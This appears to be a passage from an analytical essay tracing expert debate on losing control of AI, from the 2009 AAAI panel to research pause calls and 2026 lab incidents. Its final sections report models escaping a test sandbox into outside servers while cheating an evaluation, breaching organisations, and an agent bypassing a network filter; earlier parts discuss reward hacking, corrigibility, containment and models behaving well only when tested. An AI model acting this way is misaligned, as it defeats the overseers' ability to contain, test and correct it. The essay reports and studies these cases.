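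In the memo that launched the study, Horvitz listed eighteen topics, from jobs and privacy to neuroscience. One was "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what research would help to understand and prevent them. This approach was more open than that of the 2009 panel, which had suggested that scientists share their comfort with the public. But Horvitz also wrote that anxieties need attention even if they are unwarranted, and he expected studies to reduce them, either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by guiding efforts to make them less likely. He did not say what should happen if a study found that the danger was real and the remedies inadequate.

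The first panel reported in 2016 that it found no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humanity. It observed that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and thought nobody was likely to do so soon. In 2021 the second panel wrote that losing meaningful control becomes more worrying as AI systems grow more capable and society comes to depend on them.

Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the third panel, whose 127-page report came out on 10 November 2026. The panel concluded that risks which sounded like science fiction five years earlier were already happening, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news account *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main points. One is that cybersecurity is a major area of risk, because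 people may abuse AI and because powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm. Another is that states agree on little about how to govern AI.

The tone of the reports changed a great deal in ten years, but different people wrote each one, so the change is a poor measure of how opinion in the field shifted. The reports also don't strictly contradict one another, since the 2016 panel denied only that the threat was imminent, which doesn't rule out a danger appearing ten years later.

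The panels' forecasting record matters more for the older debate. Wooldridge's panel admitted that the 2021 report had not foreseen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released little more than a year later. In *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, Stanford HAI promised a discussion of why the field's insiders had underestimated how far they could get by scaling, which means building the same kind of program with more data and computing power. The 2009 panel had been comfortable largely because its members saw nothing on the way that could improve itself. If experts can fail to foresee such an important product little more than a year before its release, it is only weakly reassuring that they see no danger ahead. The same record should also make people cautious about experts who now give confident dates for disaster.

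### A sceptical report becomes a research programme

The panel also had a documented influence on a research agenda that took loss of control far more seriously than the interim report had. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called their agenda a natural continuation of the panel's work and similar efforts. They thanked four members of the 2009 panel (Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes and Selman) and its critic Hibbard for feedback. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the field's standard textbook. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford on the future of machine superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, which supports research on reducing large-scale risks. AAAI's magazine published the paper in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter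 supporting it.

The 2009 panel had asked for more research on verification. Russell and colleagues explained why that would not be enough. A proof about an AI system has this form:

if the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies ψ

Here φ stands for what the designers assume about the world and ψ for what they require of the machine. As Smith had argued in 1985, a system with a perfect proof can still do harm, either because φ is false or because ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt on the floor and collect it again. The designers should have required a clean floor. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because that would take a separate formal definition of what people want, which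 nobody has.

They therefore added three other problems to verification: validity, security and control. Validity means making sure that a system that meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways. Security means protecting the system from people who tamper with it. They summed up control in the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

Each of these problems gets harder if the machine can change itself. A machine that rewrites its own checking program, which Gordon's agents could not do, must verify that the new program is sound, and Gödel's incompleteness results make this difficult. A sufficiently powerful formal system cannot use its own methods in the obvious way to establish that a similar system is sound without becoming inconsistent. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could get around this.

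The paper was more hopeful about the problem illustrated by Omohundro's chess robot. Researchers had begun to look for designs for "corrigible" systems, which would not try to avoid being switched off or given a new task, and the paper called this work tractable. It also proposed research on containment. If a container that works for any AI system proved too difficult to build, it might be better to design a specific system and its container together, so that each takes account of the other's weaknesses.

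Near the end, they quoted a shortened passage from the panel's group on control. They kept its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion but replaced its scepticism about a singularity and large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. The quotation resumes with the panel's call for more research. It accurately reports what the panel recommended, but it omits the doubt most relevant to their own subject and the suggestion that scientists reassure the public.

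They did not need to show that the panel's doubts were mistaken, because they argued that even a small probability justifies some research, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. In general, a precaution that costs C and lowers the chance of a loss L by d is worth taking when

d × L > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that losing control of AI would cost a million units. A safety research programme that costs 10 units is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 100,000. A halt that costs 10,000 units must lower it by more than 1 in 100. Someone who put the total risk at 0.5 per cent could support the research but would have to reject the halt, which could lower the risk by at most 0.5 percentage points. The insurance argument therefore let sceptics and worriers agree on safety research without settling their dispute over research limits. The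 paper did not call for a halt to any work, but some people still called its agenda "anti-AI", a label its authors vigorously contested.

### What the panel's members thought later

Some but not all members of the panel became more worried after 2009. Selman gave the clearest account of why opinion had shifted by 2015. He said the main reason was that, after more than fifty years, machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had written programs for reasoning and planning assuming that somebody would supply a description of the surroundings. Even Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race for Thrun's team in 2005, had driven "blind", as Selman put it. Once a program could perceive, engineers could connect it to decades of existing techniques.

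If Selman was right, one missing part had been holding back many finished ones, and progress could speed up abruptly once somebody supplied it. That would support Arel's 2012 argument that slow progress in the past is a poor guide to how much warning people will get. Arel had also named deep learning as a promising route, and Selman now listed it among the causes of the acceleration. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman said that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came.

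He still saw important gaps. A person told that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table, but programs in 2015 generally could not work this out. Within about five years, language models answered most such questions correctly.

Horvitz remained an optimist. In January 2015, after receiving a prize from AAAI, he said of the prospect of losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", as ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* reported. He expected people to be very proactive in how they used AI. His forecast therefore depends on people taking the danger seriously, and it becomes less well founded if they relax because of it. He and Dietterich had also written an essay that placed doomsday scenarios "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

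Three months later, by contrast, Horvitz stressed the need for caution. He said on the radio programme *Science Friday* that he and Bill Gates, whom the press had cast as his opponent, agreed that these issues needed attention and that nobody should "just march ahead in a carefree manner". Galef (2015), in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, took this as a sign that the argument had moved from whether the concerns were legitimate to what to do about them. Horvitz had arguably seen the issue that way since 2009, when he admitted to mixed feelings about the singularity.

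By June 2024 Horvitz had grown more worried about opaque systems. He wrote that neural networks were gaining abilities faster than anyone was coming to understand them, and that much of how they worked remained a mystery. He wanted investment in policy to "understand, shape, and regulate" their effects. He named biosecurity, privacy, fairness and reliability among the recognised risks. He did not list loss of control, although Michie had worried in 1973 about this same case of machines whose makers do not understand how they work.

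McAllester, who had chaired the panel's group on control, continued to write about the danger. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes him telling a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines able to design better versions of themselves were inevitable and would create an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his own blog, he noted that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. He preferred the attitude of McCarthy, who used to say that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years. Given that uncertainty, McAllester thought it prudent to work on making such machines friendly.

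McAllester expected the early stages of general AI to be safe, because the machines would not yet be very intelligent, and thought they would be an excellent test bed for ideas about controlling later ones. This plan requires the safe period to last long enough for people to learn from it. McAllester himself had said that a computer might start improving itself before it could do everything people can, which could make that period short. The plan also requires methods that work on weak machines to keep working on strong ones, and a machine that can detect when people are testing it may behave well only during the tests.

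Andrew Ng, another member, became one of the best-known sceptics. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works if people will have time to deal with the problem once it appears, as they would with overcrowding on Mars, which would build up visibly over generations. But the writers who feared an intelligence explosion expected it to be fast.

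Etzioni objected on different grounds, saying that the popular dystopian picture was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reproduces the passage. A program can be clever without acting on its own, as a chess program is, but this distinction protects people only as long as developers don't combine intelligence with autonomy. Etzioni's own softbot of 1994, an early attempt to build a program that acted for its user, could destroy documents without any will of its own.

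### The survey of 2016

In 2016 Etzioni asked 193 AAAI Fellows, senior researchers honoured by the association, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, or 41 per cent. None of them chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent chose more than twenty-five years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

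In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied that the survey had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. They said Etzioni had treated anything beyond twenty-five years as too far off to matter. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the most prominent researchers worried about the risk. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

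Dafoe and Russell also cited a survey that included a question about harm. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* Etzioni had criticized, had polled the hundred most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect of human-level machines would be bad on balance or catastrophic. People already interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply to Bostrom's surveys. The response rate was 31 per cent across all the groups he polled, but 64 per cent at a conference on general AI. This casts some doubt on his figures, but Etzioni had not asked his respondents about harm at all.

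Etzioni replied that scientists should assess the risk with data and that his article had offered some. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and left the rest of the dispute to be settled by later events. The survey respondents who rejected his first interval for the arrival of superintelligence, the ten years to autumn 2026, seem to have been right. In late 2026, even executives who expected superintelligence soon were saying only that it was on its way.

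### From "think hard" to "stop"

In August 2013 Russell organised a discussion called "What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. Bryson, who spoke at it, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) that the hall was full, although it was a Friday afternoon and no research talks followed. Someone in the audience asked what the speakers were recommending. As she remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to get their act together as biological weapons scientists had under President Nixon, and to do better than the physicists had. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was also Joy's favourite precedent. But Russell was urging foresight, and Bryson does not mention any experiment he wanted stopped. Thrun, who had been on the 2009 panel, was extremely optimistic and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid.

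Two years later, hardly anyone prominent on either side wanted a ban. Slate Star Codex observed that sceptics kept repeating that human-level machines were still far off and that anyone demanding a ban on AI research was an idiot. The blogger agreed wholeheartedly with both points and said that the leaders of the movement to reduce AI risk did too.

The Future of Life Institute then published three documents that moved by stages towards research limits.

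| Document | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Developers of AI | Put systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves under strict safety and control measures |
| Open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories refused | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
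| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Nobody by name | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it |

Researchers and others drafted the Asilomar AI Principles at another Asilomar conference in 2017. The principles call for "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving systems, which is closer to NIH's rules for gene splicing than anything the AAAI panel had published. But NIH specified the type of laboratory and bacteria each experiment required, whereas the principles didn't define "strict". This made them easy to sign but left no way to tell whether a laboratory was complying.

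The 2023 letter asked for a true moratorium, and Russell was among its first signatories. It covered the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas nobody in 2009 had been able to name a threshold. The threshold was hard to apply. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month without publishing its size or how much computing its training had taken, so a rival could not tell whether its next system would be more powerful. Berg's committee could define a forbidden experiment by the DNA used in it, but a laboratory can't know for certain how powerful an AI system will be until it has trained it.

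No major laboratory announced the six-month pause that the 2023 letter called for. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched an AI company before the six months were over. Vinge's prediction about competition fits what happened that year better than any argument in the letter does. Ng called the proposal a terrible idea. Nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI, including Horvitz, published a separate letter that acknowledged risks and asked for wider cooperation on them. It did not ask for a halt, so Horvitz was still looking for other remedies fourteen years after Asilomar.

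The 2025 statement went further by setting no date for lifting the prohibition. It still did not call for relinquishment in Joy's sense, because the prohibition could end. But its conditions raise the same difficulty that a moratorium on an intelligence explosion would have faced in 2009. Scientists would have to agree that a machine was safe before anyone could build it, and the evidence that persuades scientists usually comes from building things. They could gather some of that evidence from weaker systems, as McAllester had hoped, if the results carried over.

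Earlier that year AAAI had published the report of a new presidential panel on the future of AI research, whose members included Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich. The panel also ran a survey, with 475 respondents, which included a question that apparently nobody had asked Michie's computer scientists in 1972. It asked whether research aimed at general AI should halt until people had a way to control such systems fully, and about 70 per cent opposed this. The result is good evidence that a broad halt was unpopular among the researchers who would have had to observe it, but weaker evidence about narrower limits. Full control is a demanding condition, and someone who opposed waiting for it might accept a six-month pause or a requirement to work in a sealed laboratory.

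The objection that limits would be hard to enforce had meanwhile weakened somewhat. In 2000 nobody knew how much hardware a dangerous machine would need, so nobody could tell whether a ban would work. Infobae reports AI100's estimate that developing a leading model cost about 5 million dollars in 2021 and that training one cost nearly 500 million in 2026. Smith notes that a small number of American and Chinese organisations do most of this work. Inspectors would therefore know where to look, although the few organisations that can afford to compete also have the most to lose by stopping. The inspectors' advantage might not last, since AI100's panel also expected progress to depend less on larger models and more on efficient algorithms, which are easier to hide than data centres.

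### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped the isolated environment where it was testing them. They entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. According to Infobae, nobody had ordered this, and the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation.

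Two of the older arguments are relevant to the incident. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner by maximising production, and these models pursued a high score in a similar way. Vinge had said that confinement would fail because a clever prisoner would talk its way out. These models didn't need to persuade anyone because they could break into computers, so the weakness was more ordinary than the one he described. OpenAI regained control, so the loss was only temporary and partial.

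How close the attack came to a full takeover is in dispute. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarizes a series of November lectures in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He said the agents did not escalate to seeing people as obstacles to overcome or to seeking a complete takeover. Those are large differences, because an agent that wants only a better score may stop when it has one. The incident is better evidence that agents will break out of a container for a trivial goal than that they will pursue a grand one. Omohundro's argument did not require a grand goal either, only a machine able to see that breaking the rules would help.

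Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press then reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

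These were research limits, and they went further than anything the 2009 panel had recommended, but each company set its own and could lift them by itself. According to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*), by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. The September pause may have delayed some work, but OpenAI's users had a new flagship model within two months.

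*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) summarises a September essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a call for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing the most advanced work, with more outside observers. A pact between rivals needs early notice of cheating, which observers could supply. Zvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI later agreed to admit evaluators in at least some form, and that Amodei published a second essay on what legislation should contain. Franzen was less afraid of the machines than of people who would use them to oppress and kill others. Hibbard had said much the same in 2010. Pacing the research would not by itself prevent such use.

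Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had written that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Wang wanted the whole industry to depart from its "default path" but did not ask it to stop. Christiano thought developers should probably slow down immediately, until they had the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. He estimated the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a judgment that can't be checked against any record of past takeovers.

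Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself, and Amodei and Wang run laboratories. In 2009 the panel could discount the warnings partly because they came from outside the field. By 2026 that reason no longer applied, but there was a new one, that people who profit from a technology may exaggerate its power. Exaggeration would not explain why they asked for outside observers and new laws, which had disadvantages for them. Their companies nevertheless kept competing. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the same week that Zvi's newsletter listed the new models, and it then had shareholders as well as rivals to consider before pausing again.
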